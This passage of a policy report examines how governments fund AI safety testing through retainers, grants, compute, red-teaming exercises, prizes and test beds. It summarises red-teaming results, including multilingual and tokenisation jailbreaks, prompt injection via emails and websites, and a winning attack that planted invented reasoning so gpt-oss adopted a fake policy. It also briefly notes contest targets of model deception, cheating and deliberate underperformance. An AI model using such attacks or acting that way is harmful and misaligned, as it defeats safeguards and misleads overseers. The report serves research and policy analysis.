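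A multi-year retainer pays people to be available, so it covers the work that is hardest to list in advance, such as reviewing strangers' code, dealing with a dependency the day it breaks, and turning down features that would be a burden later. It also helps keep experienced people. If a maintainer has a 15% chance of leaving at each contract renewal (an invented figure), the chance that they are still there after three years is 17% with quarterly contracts, which have 11 renewals, and 72% with yearly contracts, which have two.

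Under a retainer, maintainers may grow complacent, or a government may keep paying for software nobody needs. A yearly review with six months' notice would limit waste without putting the maintainer's job at risk every quarter. The funder could also pay an outsider to check a random sample of tests each year, and should reward maintainers for retiring bad tests as well as repairing them.

Arcadia said £90,000 a quarter would pay for about three full-time staff. At that rate, a three-year retainer for Inspect Evals would cost about £1.1 million, less than 1% of AISI's extra £120 million. Assuming, as before, that an engineer costs £120,000 a year, the retainer would pay for itself if it saved users three engineers' time each year, for instance by sparing 30 teams about 180 hours each. The register may have reduced the work needed since Arcadia made its estimate, so AISI should ask for an updated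 figure before signing.

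## Research grants and pooled funds

Besides paying to maintain existing software, governments give outsiders grants for new research. Sometimes they pool their money with charities and companies so that one application reaches many funders. AISI's Alignment Project is one such pooled fund. It pays for research on alignment, which looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend, and on control, which aims to stop them doing harm even when they try to. Little of this work produces testing software, but the project accepts code as a research output and its rules are public, so it is a good example of what a government gets for a research grant.

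### The Alignment Project from call to award

AISI opened the call on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could send a short first application, called an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and it had to pass on all five.

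AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and gave each team a research sponsor, an expert who spent about four weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, so sponsors did not vote on proposals they had helped to write. Sixty projects, about 7.5% of applications, won funding.

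The short first stage saved applicants a lot of work. Suppose an expression of interest takes 3 days to write and a full proposal takes 15 (both invented figures), and a researcher costs £120,000 a year, or about £545 per working day. The applicants' time across both stages would have cost about £2.1 million. If all 800 had written full proposals, their time would have cost about £6.5 million, nearly a quarter of the £27 million fund.

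Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits when the fund launched. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also mentions credits for calling developers' models, which most grants of computing time don't cover. AISI's researchers can advise a team throughout its project. Companies may get venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business.

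AISI picked out three projects to illustrate the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. All three could turn out to be important, but none is a tool that testers could install soon.

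The payment rules suit universities better than small software teams. A grantee normally spends the money first and claims it back monthly. A non-profit with a wage bill of £30,000 a month would claim for January in mid-February and might not be paid until mid-March, by which time it would have paid out £60,000. AISI may pay one instalment in advance, but only in exceptional cases. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, so a small employer takes a risk when it hires someone for the project.

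### Whether the £27 million was awarded

Official statements differ on whether the £27 million was awarded or only made available. The government described the money as available in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and promised a second round that summer. According to the current version of the project's website, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

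The newer statement is probably correct. It implies an average of about £450,000 per project, well within the permitted range, and if the first round used up the whole fund, that would help explain why there was no second. The amount awarded may differ from the amount paid, since grantees claim the money as they go. The total may also include computing credits.

The fund began with £15 million. New partners added £12 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which is about 21% of the £27 million total. The website lists 16 funders, among them the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The grants went to projects in eight countries. British taxpayers are therefore paying for some research abroad, but foreign governments are also contributing to a British programme, which is a modest but practical way to limit free riding between countries.

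In *Our priority research areas*, AISI said it expected to take applications again in summer 2026. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This is hard on the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out. They had spent weeks on full proposals with expert help, and AISI had told applicants they could revise and resubmit in a later round. Small software groups may lose their programmers between rounds, whereas universities can usually keep professors employed.

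### Who owns the results

DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for projects that the British science ministry pays for, does not require grantees to release their code. The grantee owns everything it produces during the project and can choose any licence or none. The government gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use this material to support other projects, and may publish it, sell it or pass it on.

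The government could therefore publish a grantee's code itself if it had a copy, which it can secure by listing the code among the project's deliverables. It doesn't have to list the code, because AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows deliverables to be papers, code, simulations, experiments, services or prototypes. A team could build a useful tool, deliver a paper about it and keep the tool private. When someone at a webinar for applicants asked how the programme would make its results accessible to the public, AISI's written answer cited the requirement for practical use but no specific measures.

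Two projects in the same fund can also have different obligations. The agreement with the ministry covers only the projects the ministry pays for, and the other funders may set their own terms. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that investors might have concerns about commercial information. Applicants may not know which rules apply until they know which funder has chosen them.

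If the government required grantees to release their code, it would also have to specify the type of licence. Code published online without a licence is still under copyright, so others can read it but generally have no right to build on it. A permissive licence like Inspect's allows closed versions, whereas a copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms, which keeps improvements open but deters some companies. A permissive licence is usually better for a safety test, because the main aim is for developers to run the test.

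### Public money, public code

The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity, began campaigning in 2017 under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" It argues that when taxpayers pay for public-sector software, everyone should be free to use it. The same reasoning applies to research grants. If the code stays private, the next team may have to rewrite it with more public money, and outsiders cannot check whether a bug produced the published result.

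A US government task force took a similar view in 2023, when it planned a national AI research resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. Dempsey and Santhanam (2025), in *Why open source is integral to US AI research infrastructure*, quote its advice that the organisations running the resource "should adopt the principle of open source" for products developed with federal funds. The task force wanted only to encourage openness for software that researchers write with the resource.

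There are good reasons for exceptions. Some code would help attackers, some datasets contain personal information, and a held-out test set is useless once it is public. A grantee may have built on a partner's software that it has no right to release. Preparing code for other people to use also takes time. At £120,000 a year, three weeks of an engineer's work costs about £7,000, which is worth spending on a widely useful test but not on a script that draws one graph. The team can publish such a script as it is, with a warning that nobody maintains it.

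Grantees have less commercial reason to withhold code here than in most research programmes, because the ministry's agreement already requires the funded work to be non-commercial. A sensible rule would require them to release code under an open licence within a few months of the project's end unless the funder agrees to an exception in writing. The ministry also has the right to ask for an exit plan when a grant finishes, which it could use to find out who, if anyone, will maintain the code.

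### Programmes that fund tools and programmes that fund papers

AISI also runs smaller grants. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 systemic safety seed grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for research on how AI could disrupt systems such as finance, healthcare and transport. AISI ran the grants with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder.

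Canada pays for research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that runs part of the national AI safety programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a grant programme for safe machine learning, which it set up with Coefficient Giving. The US defence agency DARPA began its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019.

| Programme | Sum | Recipients | Rule on releasing code | Main open output |
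|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | 60 projects in eight countries | None in the ministry's standard terms; other funders may differ | Too early to judge |
| AISI systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 each | 20 projects | Set by the grant terms | Research from separate projects |
| Canada, through CIFAR | Part of C$50 million over five years | Mostly researchers in Canada | Varies by project | Mostly research; one team is working on a tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence |
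| NSF safety grants | $10.9 million in the first round, 2023 | 11 university projects | NSF encourages sharing; grantees usually keep the copyright | Papers, and code from individual projects |
| DARPA's GARD | Varied by contract | Companies and universities | Set in each contract | Armory, and work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |

Only GARD set out to build shared testing software. Some of its teams designed defences for machine-learning systems and others tried to break them, so DARPA needed to test every defence under the same conditions, which it did with Armory. A tester names the model, data, attack and defence in a file, and Armory runs the combination in a container and measures how much accuracy the model loses. GARD also paid for work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences that IBM had started. Microsoft's Counterfit used the same library,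 so public money had improved part of a company's tool.

Armory had users from the beginning because DARPA's own teams needed it, much as AISI's staff needed Inspect. A professor with an NSF grant, however, gets credit from universities and other academics mostly for papers, so the code has to produce the results but doesn't have to be easy for a stranger to install. Eleven such projects can advance the science a good deal without producing anything testers can use.

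DARPA's Armory mainly tests systems that recognise images, sounds and video, so it is little help with language models that act as agents. A tool tailored to one research programme can lose most of its users when the technology changes, even if the programme was well run.

A government that wants research papers can reasonably let researchers choose the topics. If it wants software, it should name the software as a deliverable, find some users before the work starts, and budget for engineers. One call for proposals can't easily cover both, because reviewers would have to compare, for example, a new theory with a better log viewer.

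### Grants of computing time

Some grants provide computing time instead of cash. The US National AI Research Resource began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot led by the NSF. Government agencies and companies contributed computing power, data, software, models and training, which researchers could apply to use. In August 2025 the pilot added a scheme for closer work with the companies. Under it, IBM, the software company Red Hat and the shared data centre Mass Open Cloud offered computing and open models to selected projects.

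This is cheap for taxpayers, but the donors also benefit. Researchers using the Mass Open Cloud learn to use Red Hat's products, and some may later recommend them to an employer. Dempsey and Santhanam, who are enthusiastic about the arrangement, are from Red Hat and IBM respectively. The Mass Open Cloud runs on open-source software, so a project can move elsewhere more easily when the free computing ends. A funder should insist that any company donating computing to safety projects make it similarly easy to move.

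Britain made a smaller offer to open-source developers in June 2026, setting aside 160,000 GPU-hours (hours on the chips that run AI models) for the best projects from a weekend competition. The press release *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) valued this at more than £500,000, or a little over £3 an hour. Each team gets 10,000 to 20,000 hours, enough for 8 to 16 teams (Alford, 2026, *Open Source AI Builder Pack*). Government engineers will mentor some of the teams, and those mentored will share £10,000 in cash from Mozilla's charitable foundation.

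None of the winners the government announced was building a safety tool. Their projects help people find libraries and toilets, for example, or identify hospital patients whom the waiting-list system has missed. The offer still indicates what such a grant would do for safety testing. With 15,000 GPU-hours, a team could run a downloadable model on eight GPUs continuously for about 11 weeks. This would be very valuable to a university group that has written a good test but can't afford to run it. It would be of little use to the maintainers of Inspect Evals, who were short of engineers. Because the grant provides time on a public supercomputer, it also wouldn't cover the cost of calls to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which only those companies can run.

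Britain has larger compute allocations, though safety is not prominent among their aims. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Its listed priorities include nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technology. Adding safety testing to the list would cost nothing extra, but safety projects would compete with the others for time on the same machine.

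Competition for that machine is growing. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation of Britain's public AI supercomputers, which found that they had enough capacity for their first-phase users but that demand was starting to approach the limit. In three months, start-ups filed more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The offer to the competition winners is about 0.2% of that total. While a supercomputer has idle time, giving some to a safety project costs little more than the electricity. Once it is full, every hour given to a safety project displaces other research, so the government should count that hour at its full value.

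The evaluation also provides some outcome data, which is rare for grants in this field. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects on the machines, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is encouraging, but users have a reason to praise a free supercomputer, and some would have found computing elsewhere. The figure covers every kind of AI research, so it is weak evidence about safety tools.

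### Novelty against usefulness

Critics of research grants say reviewers prefer new ideas to software that works. The Alignment Project's criteria support this criticism. A proposal had to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", and it had to meet the innovation criterion as well as all the others. An application to repair 50 broken tests in Inspect Evals would probably have failed, even if the repairs would have saved testers thousands of hours.

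AISI would presumably reply that the Alignment Project exists to find out how to make highly capable AI systems reliably do what people intend. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and maintaining existing tools won't solve it. The fund's criteria also include tangible results with a practical use, which should exclude some papers with no practical use. This is a fair defence of the project, but maintainers still have nowhere to apply. They need a separate fund, along the lines of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency.

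A novelty rule can also distort applications. A maintainer who needs £100,000 for routine repairs has an incentive to propose a new feature and do the repairs alongside it.

### Review times and the pace of AI

Grant review can be slow compared with AI development. AISI planned to notify Alignment Project applicants 14 to 16 weeks after the call opened. The government announced the awards in February 2026, nearly seven months after the call, though some applicants may have heard sooner. Projects last one year by default, according to AISI's *How to apply*. An idea from July 2025 might therefore take 19 months to produce its final results, longer than AI systems took to pass human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark.

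How much the delay matters depends on what the grant is for. A theory of incentives will probably be as useful in 2027 as it was in 2025, but hacking challenges designed for 2025 models may be too easy by the time they are ready. A funder could use full review for long projects and a faster process for tests that will soon go out of date.

AISI has already tried a quicker approach. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025, with awards of £50,000 to £200,000 and a published timetable of at most about ten weeks from first application to decision. Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the money. This is the right test of additionality, but an applicant has every reason to claim to meet it, and a reviewer can seldom check.

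Faster grant decisions don't help if a team then has no time to hire. AISI recommended that the Alignment Project grants it funded directly last four to six months, and it wanted work to begin about two weeks after signing. An engineer who has to give three months' notice could arrive halfway through the grant. When applicants raised the problem, AISI replied that they could include hiring time in their plans and that a later start was possible. Longer grants with quick decisions would be better for software projects.

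### What companies get for their contributions

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which sell AI models or the computing behind them, help fund the Alignment Project. They could steer research towards topics that suit them, because the rules let each funder score proposals by its own criteria.

OpenAI's effect on the programme could be large or negligible. At £450,000 per project, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60. If the other funders would have supported the 12 it chose anyway, OpenAI's preferences affected only who paid. But it decided a fifth of the programme if it chose 12 from below the cut-off. Applicants may also propose what they think a company wants to hear, and it would be impossible to tell from a list of winners whether they had.

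OpenAI gives a good reason for contributing to the Alignment Project. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The company also benefits directly, since it can use any alignment method the project publishes. It would gain much less from a study of whether developers keep their safety promises. The project's two main research questions are about making AI systems safe, not about checking up on developers. AISI may well have chosen them on their merits, but a developer would also be happy to fund them.

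Company money lets the project do more. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, it might have funded 48 projects instead of 60. Public money seems to have attracted private money here rather than crowding it out, although OpenAI might otherwise have spent the money on its own alignment research or given it to another charity.

Advisers from outside companies can also steer a fund. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, received a grant. A separate panel and a selection board make the decisions, and AISI says it takes conflicts of interest into account, so the grant is not evidence of favouritism. In a field with so few experts, the people best able to advise a fund will often have links to its applicants.

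A pooled fund could limit steering by combining all contributions and ranking proposals by one set of criteria. Some companies might then give less, since they would have no say in the results. A milder safeguard would be to publish which funder paid for each project and where the main panel had ranked it. Anyone could then see whether companies were supporting proposals that the panel would have turned down.

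The same rankings would help AISI measure what the grants achieve. After two years, it could compare the projects that only just won funding with the shortlisted ones that only just missed it. For grants that fund testing tools, AISI should also count how many outside groups still run the code a year after the grant ends.

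## Public red-teaming exercises, prizes and test beds

A public red-teaming exercise brings in dozens or hundreds of people, often unpaid, to attack AI systems for a few hours or weeks, whereas grants pay a small number of teams to work for months. A prize pays only the people who succeed, and a test bed is a shared facility for testing models that developers submit. Governments have tried all three, and the public benefit of each depends heavily on what the organisers release afterwards.

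### How an exercise runs

Singapore's IMDA, the agency behind Project Moonshot, has held two exercises. The second took place in January 2026, and IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes each stage.

IMDA recruited through partner institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries, which nominated more than 80 people with backgrounds in AI, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. All could work in English and a language of their own country. IMDA trained them first, because a sociologist who can sound official in Khmer may not know how a chatbot's filters work.

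The organisers also need systems for participants to attack. IMDA used seven simulated applications built on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma and Singapore's SEA-LION, so it didn't have to negotiate access with a developer. But nobody uses these applications outside the exercise, so fixing them doesn't protect anyone. A developer that submits a real product gets findings it can act on, but it may want a say in what the organisers publish.

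The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest in which each flag represented the personal or company data that a real product might leak. Testers had three hours, split equally between English and their regional language, to extract the flags. Every tester had different flags, so copying was useless. A challenge was worth up to 500 points and lost value as more people solved it. Only six testers solved all seven challenges in both languages.

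Attacks that exploit how a model splits text into small units succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in the regional languages. Attacks that exploit politeness and social custom succeeded more often in English (38%) than in the regional languages (26%). Safeguards are therefore not always weaker outside English, and a developer would need results for each kind of attack to know what to fix.

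Judging is harder when the failure is a matter of opinion, such as a biased answer. The organisers have to write guidance for borderline cases and train people to apply it. They also have to describe each flaw well enough for the developer to reproduce it. A 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON concentrated on describing flaws. Participants all used Inspect to report flaws in a single model, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. The 2023 event, held in partnership with the White House, had looked for one-off prompts that made several models fail.

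### Three exercises in late 2024

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three exercises that governments ran with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations. They conclude that the approach produces meaningful results and would work in most countries that develop AI. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, so they are partly judging their own events.

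The first exercise was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any adult living in the United States could join the online red team, and 457 people enrolled. In September and October 2024 they attacked three language models. The pilot also included other kinds of testing, and covered seven applications from five organisations in all (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

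NIST (2025) chose three harmless tasks to represent more serious risks. Getting a television guide to reveal a plot twist represented leaking private or dangerous information. Getting a meal planner to ignore an allergy represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias. Getting a travel guide to invent a landmark represented stating falsehoods confidently. An application also failed if it withheld information it was supposed to give. This rule is sensible because a chatbot that refused every question would otherwise look safe.

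Even with such simple tasks, NIST's annotators often couldn't tell whether an application had failed. They assessed 508 conversations from all three kinds of testing. In the larger of two sets of judgements, they recorded 185 failures and 445 passes, and could not decide in the other 111 cases (15%). A smaller set, which NIST calls calibrated, had 49 failures in 267 judgements. Neither set gives a success rate for the red team, because both include conversations in which nobody was trying to cause a failure.

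NIST also scored each application's risk out of 10. The red-teaming score averages one score from the annotators and one from the testers' own questionnaires. For one travel guide these were 3.52 and 2.24, giving 2.88. A short list of prompts fixed in advance gave the same application only 0.72, so the red team exposed problems that the list had missed. With one meal planner, however, a list of eight prompts gave 6.30 and the red team only 3.39, so NIST could have got the higher score without recruiting anyone. These are examples from a pilot, but they suggest that organisers should run a cheap fixed test first and then use volunteers to look for problems it can't find.

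The second exercise took place at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), near Washington, in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues chose its red team from the 30 top scorers in the ARIA exercise. Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. Two groups of testers tried to cause failures in six of the risk categories in NIST's guidance on generative AI, then judged whether those categories were useful for red-teaming.

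According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of NIST's risk categories were also too vague to use. The exercise was a cheap and useful test of guidance that companies were already trying to follow.

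The third exercise, Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, tested for cultural bias. It began in November 2024 with 54 experts from nine countries. The six from Japan included people from two universities and the country's AI safety institute (University of Tokyo, 2024). More than 300 people from seven of the countries joined an online round in December, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

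The participants tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION. IMDA told the experts to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models, and they still elicited 1,335 biased answers in half a day. Flattering questions were particularly effective at eliciting bias. A model that declined to name a country's ugliest people might still say which province had the prettiest.

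Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes, but this share depends on how many prompts people tried in each language and how good their English was, so it is not a failure rate. IMDA also reports that 86% of successes took only one prompt. This partly reflects its scoring system, which encouraged single prompts because they are easier to turn into automatic tests.

### What the three exercises left behind

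The three exercises differed widely in what they left for people who weren't there:

| Exercise | Testers | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 457 enrolled | Plans, software, instructions, questionnaires and summary results |
| CAMLIS | Chosen from ARIA's 30 top scorers | A brief account by the organisers, and press reports |
| Singapore 2024 | 54 experts, and more than 300 people online | The method, a list of the main biases in each country, and a full report |

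Singapore did best, publishing IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) within about two months of the online round. IMDA also planned to build automatic tests from the prompts, since it found human red teaming and annotation "very resource-intensive". If those tests work, other governments can check new models for the same biases without bringing in 54 experts.

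NIST promised in *AI Evaluations* to share the output from all three kinds of ARIA testing so that researchers could develop better measures of AI's effects on society. NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* lists materials including the plans, the software and a workshop recording, but no conversations. In September 2026 NIST added a manual for planning similar evaluations. Another agency could use these materials to repeat the exercise, but without the conversations it couldn't check the annotators' judgements or reuse the attacks that worked.

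The full report on the CAMLIS event never came out. One participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hints at a political reason by pointing to the date, January 2025, when President Trump returned to office. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED, according to The Decoder, that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

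There is good evidence that officials held the report back, because it includes the account of someone who helped write it. The evidence about their motive is weaker. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden, and NIST published its ARIA results in November 2025, under Trump, so the government did not withhold everything from the same programme. The organisers still seem constrained, as Kennedy and colleagues were calling their government partner "undisclosed" a year after the event.

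Representatives of the companies attended the CAMLIS event and could learn about the flaws in their own products, but their customers and other developers whose models might have the same weaknesses could not. In effect, public money paid for a private consultation for four companies. A government can prevent this by agreeing with its partners, before an exercise begins, on a publication date that gives developers time for repairs, and by giving the non-profit that runs the exercise the right to publish if officials don't.

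### What public events miss

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* is the most thorough outside study of public red teaming, though it isn't entirely independent. Singh and colleagues wrote it for Data & Society, a research institute, with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helped host the 2023 DEF CON event. The study draws on 26 interviews, observation of three events and a review of the research literature. The fieldwork began at DEF CON and also covered projects on elections and on a local community's concerns about AI.

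Their main criticism is that the public is involved too late. Volunteers can attack a system that a company has already built, but they have no say in whether the company should have built it or what it is for. For instance, testers could show that a chatbot gives bad advice about welfare benefits, but the exercise gives them no way to object that a welfare office shouldn't use a chatbot at all.

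Singh and colleagues also think that typing prompts into a model is too narrow a form of red teaming. Military and safety engineers look at the organisation around a system as well, because accidents often come from routine decisions and poor communication. For example, an inspector with access to staff and records might quickly find out that a developer's safety team had only two days to review a product, which no amount of prompting would reveal.

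People also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour by a model. Singh and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google had apparently tried to correct one bias and caused a different failure. A public exercise can reveal such disagreements, but counting successful attacks can't settle them.

They see a separate benefit in education, because people learn how AI models fail by making them fail. This has some value, but a government that mainly wants to educate the public should judge an exercise by what participants learned rather than by how many flaws they found.

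Participants also do not have to act on the results. ARIA's leader told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the programme was research and not designed for oversight or certification. A company whose application scored badly stayed anonymous and did not have to change it.

### Paying for results

A prize, unlike a research grant, pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess beforehand who will do well. Prizes suit red teaming because the best attacker may be a student whom no grant panel would consider, and because organisers can often verify a result by running the attack again.

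The UK institute's spring 2025 contest with Gray Swan was very cheap for what it produced. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. This excludes staff and computing costs, and many of the successes were probably variations on one another. Even so, a handful of salaried specialists could hardly have made 1.8 million attempts in a month.

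About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who made 100 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, and models and attackers vary, but a low success rate may still offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

A single successful attack on a model is a weak finding when many people are trying to break it. In a competition run by Gray Swan with more than 400 participants, at least one attack worked against each of 13 leading models. Participants made more than 250,000 attempts, or about 19,000 per model, so it would have been remarkable if any model had withstood them all. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the more useful results that models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them and that more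 capable models were not always safer.

Attackers in that competition tried to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in material such as emails and websites. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Organisers should therefore put most of the prize money on the hardest targets, since attacks that beat them can be used to test everyone else's models. CAISI receives the competition data, including the attackers' strategies. This will help its own tests, but outsiders will benefit only if CAISI or Gray Swan shares what it can.

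Prizes cost society more than the government spends on them, because much of the entrants' work is unpaid. Suppose 40 teams each spend £15,000 worth of time on a contest with £200,000 in prizes (all invented figures). The government pays £200,000, but the work costs society £600,000, and much of it may be duplicated. If every team has an equal chance, each would win £5,000 on average. Teams will therefore enter only if they also value the experience or publicity, and those that can't afford to work unpaid will stay away.

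DARPA dealt with this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to enter, and seven finalists $2 million each after the semi-final. The top three then shared $8.5 million. The contest thus combined grants and prizes, with more than two-thirds of the $29.5 million paid out before the final.

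DARPA's organisers planted flaws in real programs, which let them score the systems against known answers. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. The rules required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four of the seven had done so when DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million to help teams use their systems on important software.

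This prize is a better model for buying a tool than the Alignment Project's grants, whose standard terms let teams keep their code private. It gives teams a strong reason to accept open release, and they know the condition before they start. The condition may put off companies with valuable software of their own, and a winning program still needs someone to maintain it. A funder could hold back part of each prize until outsiders have installed the program and got it working.

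The same month, OpenAI ran a private contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in its downloadable gpt-oss models. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) lists the kinds of flaws OpenAI wanted found, including deception, cheating on tasks, and deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI had little commercial need to pay outsiders to find embarrassing behaviour in its own product.

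The contest also produced public knowledge. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a symposium where winning teams presented their work. One team got past the model's rules by adding invented reasoning to a prompt, so that the model treated a made-up policy as its own. OpenAI promised at the launch to release a set of tests based on the findings it confirmed.

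Weedon welcomes the contest but objects that OpenAI did not explain how it would decide which findings to act on. The emphasis on novelty also excluded known problems, even those that affect many people, such as safeguards that work badly in some languages. OpenAI is entitled to spend its own money on the flaws that interest it, but a government prize could reward the best tests for neglected problems as well as the cleverest new attacks.

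### NIST's shared test bed

On 24 July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, in which the agency tests models that developers submit. It keeps the test data secret so that nobody can train a model on it, and publishes the scores on a leaderboard with a measure of their uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

Organisations can also join by supplying a private dataset and a task for models to perform on it. A hospital, for instance, could learn which models read its scans best without giving the scans to any AI company or building its own testing system. NIST protects both data and models as controlled government information. According to NIST's *FAQs*, anyone who accepts the rules and the participation agreement may take part if the model works with NIST's software.

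The evaluation period began in August with three image-analysis tasks, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* places in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The quantum science task uses data on quantum dots, tiny structures used in quantum computing research, and the public safety task involves analysing events in video. None of the tasks tests whether a model is dangerous. A high score on the genomics task could show that a model reads genetic data well, but not whether it would help someone misuse that knowledge.

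The programme is also very small so far, having started with results from a single model, and will at first accept only a few more models and tests. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but has set no dates for the later phases. It warns that scores on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. For AI safety, the programme's main value at present is its infrastructure, which could later hold secret tests of hacking or biological knowledge if NIST chose to add them and had strong enough security.

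### Test beds compared with downloadable tools

With a downloadable framework such as Inspect, the government pays for the code, and each user pays for computing, model access and staff. With a test bed, the government pays for nearly everything, and its bill rises with every model it tests. This helps small developers that have no evaluation team, but it may also give rich companies free testing that they would otherwise have bought.

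Someone who downloads Inspect can start the same afternoon and investigate any question they like, while NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and only on tasks it has accepted. A developer preparing a launch may be unable to wait for NIST. But a test bed can hold data that its owner would not let people download, and a developer may trust NIST with a model that it would not give to a rival.

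A test is easier to repeat with a downloadable tool, because anyone with the code, questions and settings can run it again. Their results may still differ if they use another version of the software or a different grader. A test bed avoids this by treating every model alike, which makes scores easier to compare. But outsiders can't rerun the test to check NIST's work, and nobody could rerun it if the agency closed the facility.

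A public leaderboard creates another problem because a developer can submit many versions of a model and advertise the best score. Suppose a developer entered ten equally good versions, each with the 2-point standard error of the earlier 400-question test, and their errors were independent. The best score would then be about 3 points too high on average. In practice the errors would probably be correlated, which would make the effect smaller, but a test bed should still limit entries or publish every score.

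A government could combine the two approaches by running its test bed on an open framework. It would publish the code and some practice questions, and keep only the scored questions private. Developers could then find faults in their own setup before joining the queue, and outsiders could check the scoring code for mistakes.

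## Which tools and test material to publish

A test bed with open code and private questions guards against two separate risks, attackers using a published tool and developers training models on a published test. School arithmetic problems are useless to a criminal, but they stop measuring a model's arithmetic ability once it has learned the answers. A list of working attacks on a bank's chatbot is dangerous as soon as it is published, even though no model has trained on it.

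### The case for openness

Outsiders can check an open method. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. People who can't see the evaluation have to take the claim on trust. François and colleagues note that some commercial systems used as content filters don't reveal the probability behind each decision. Without it, outsiders can't calculate how many more harmful messages a stricter setting would catch, or how many harmless ones it would block.

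Openness also makes results comparable. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. If one institute stops an agent after 30 messages and another after 300, they may report different scores for the same model. If both publish their code and settings, readers can see why the scores differ.

When a working test is published, small organisations pay only to run it, and fewer teams write the same test. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies now pay separately for red teaming and monitoring to make up for weak public tests, without adding to any shared stock of tools or test material. They don't measure how much money this wastes.

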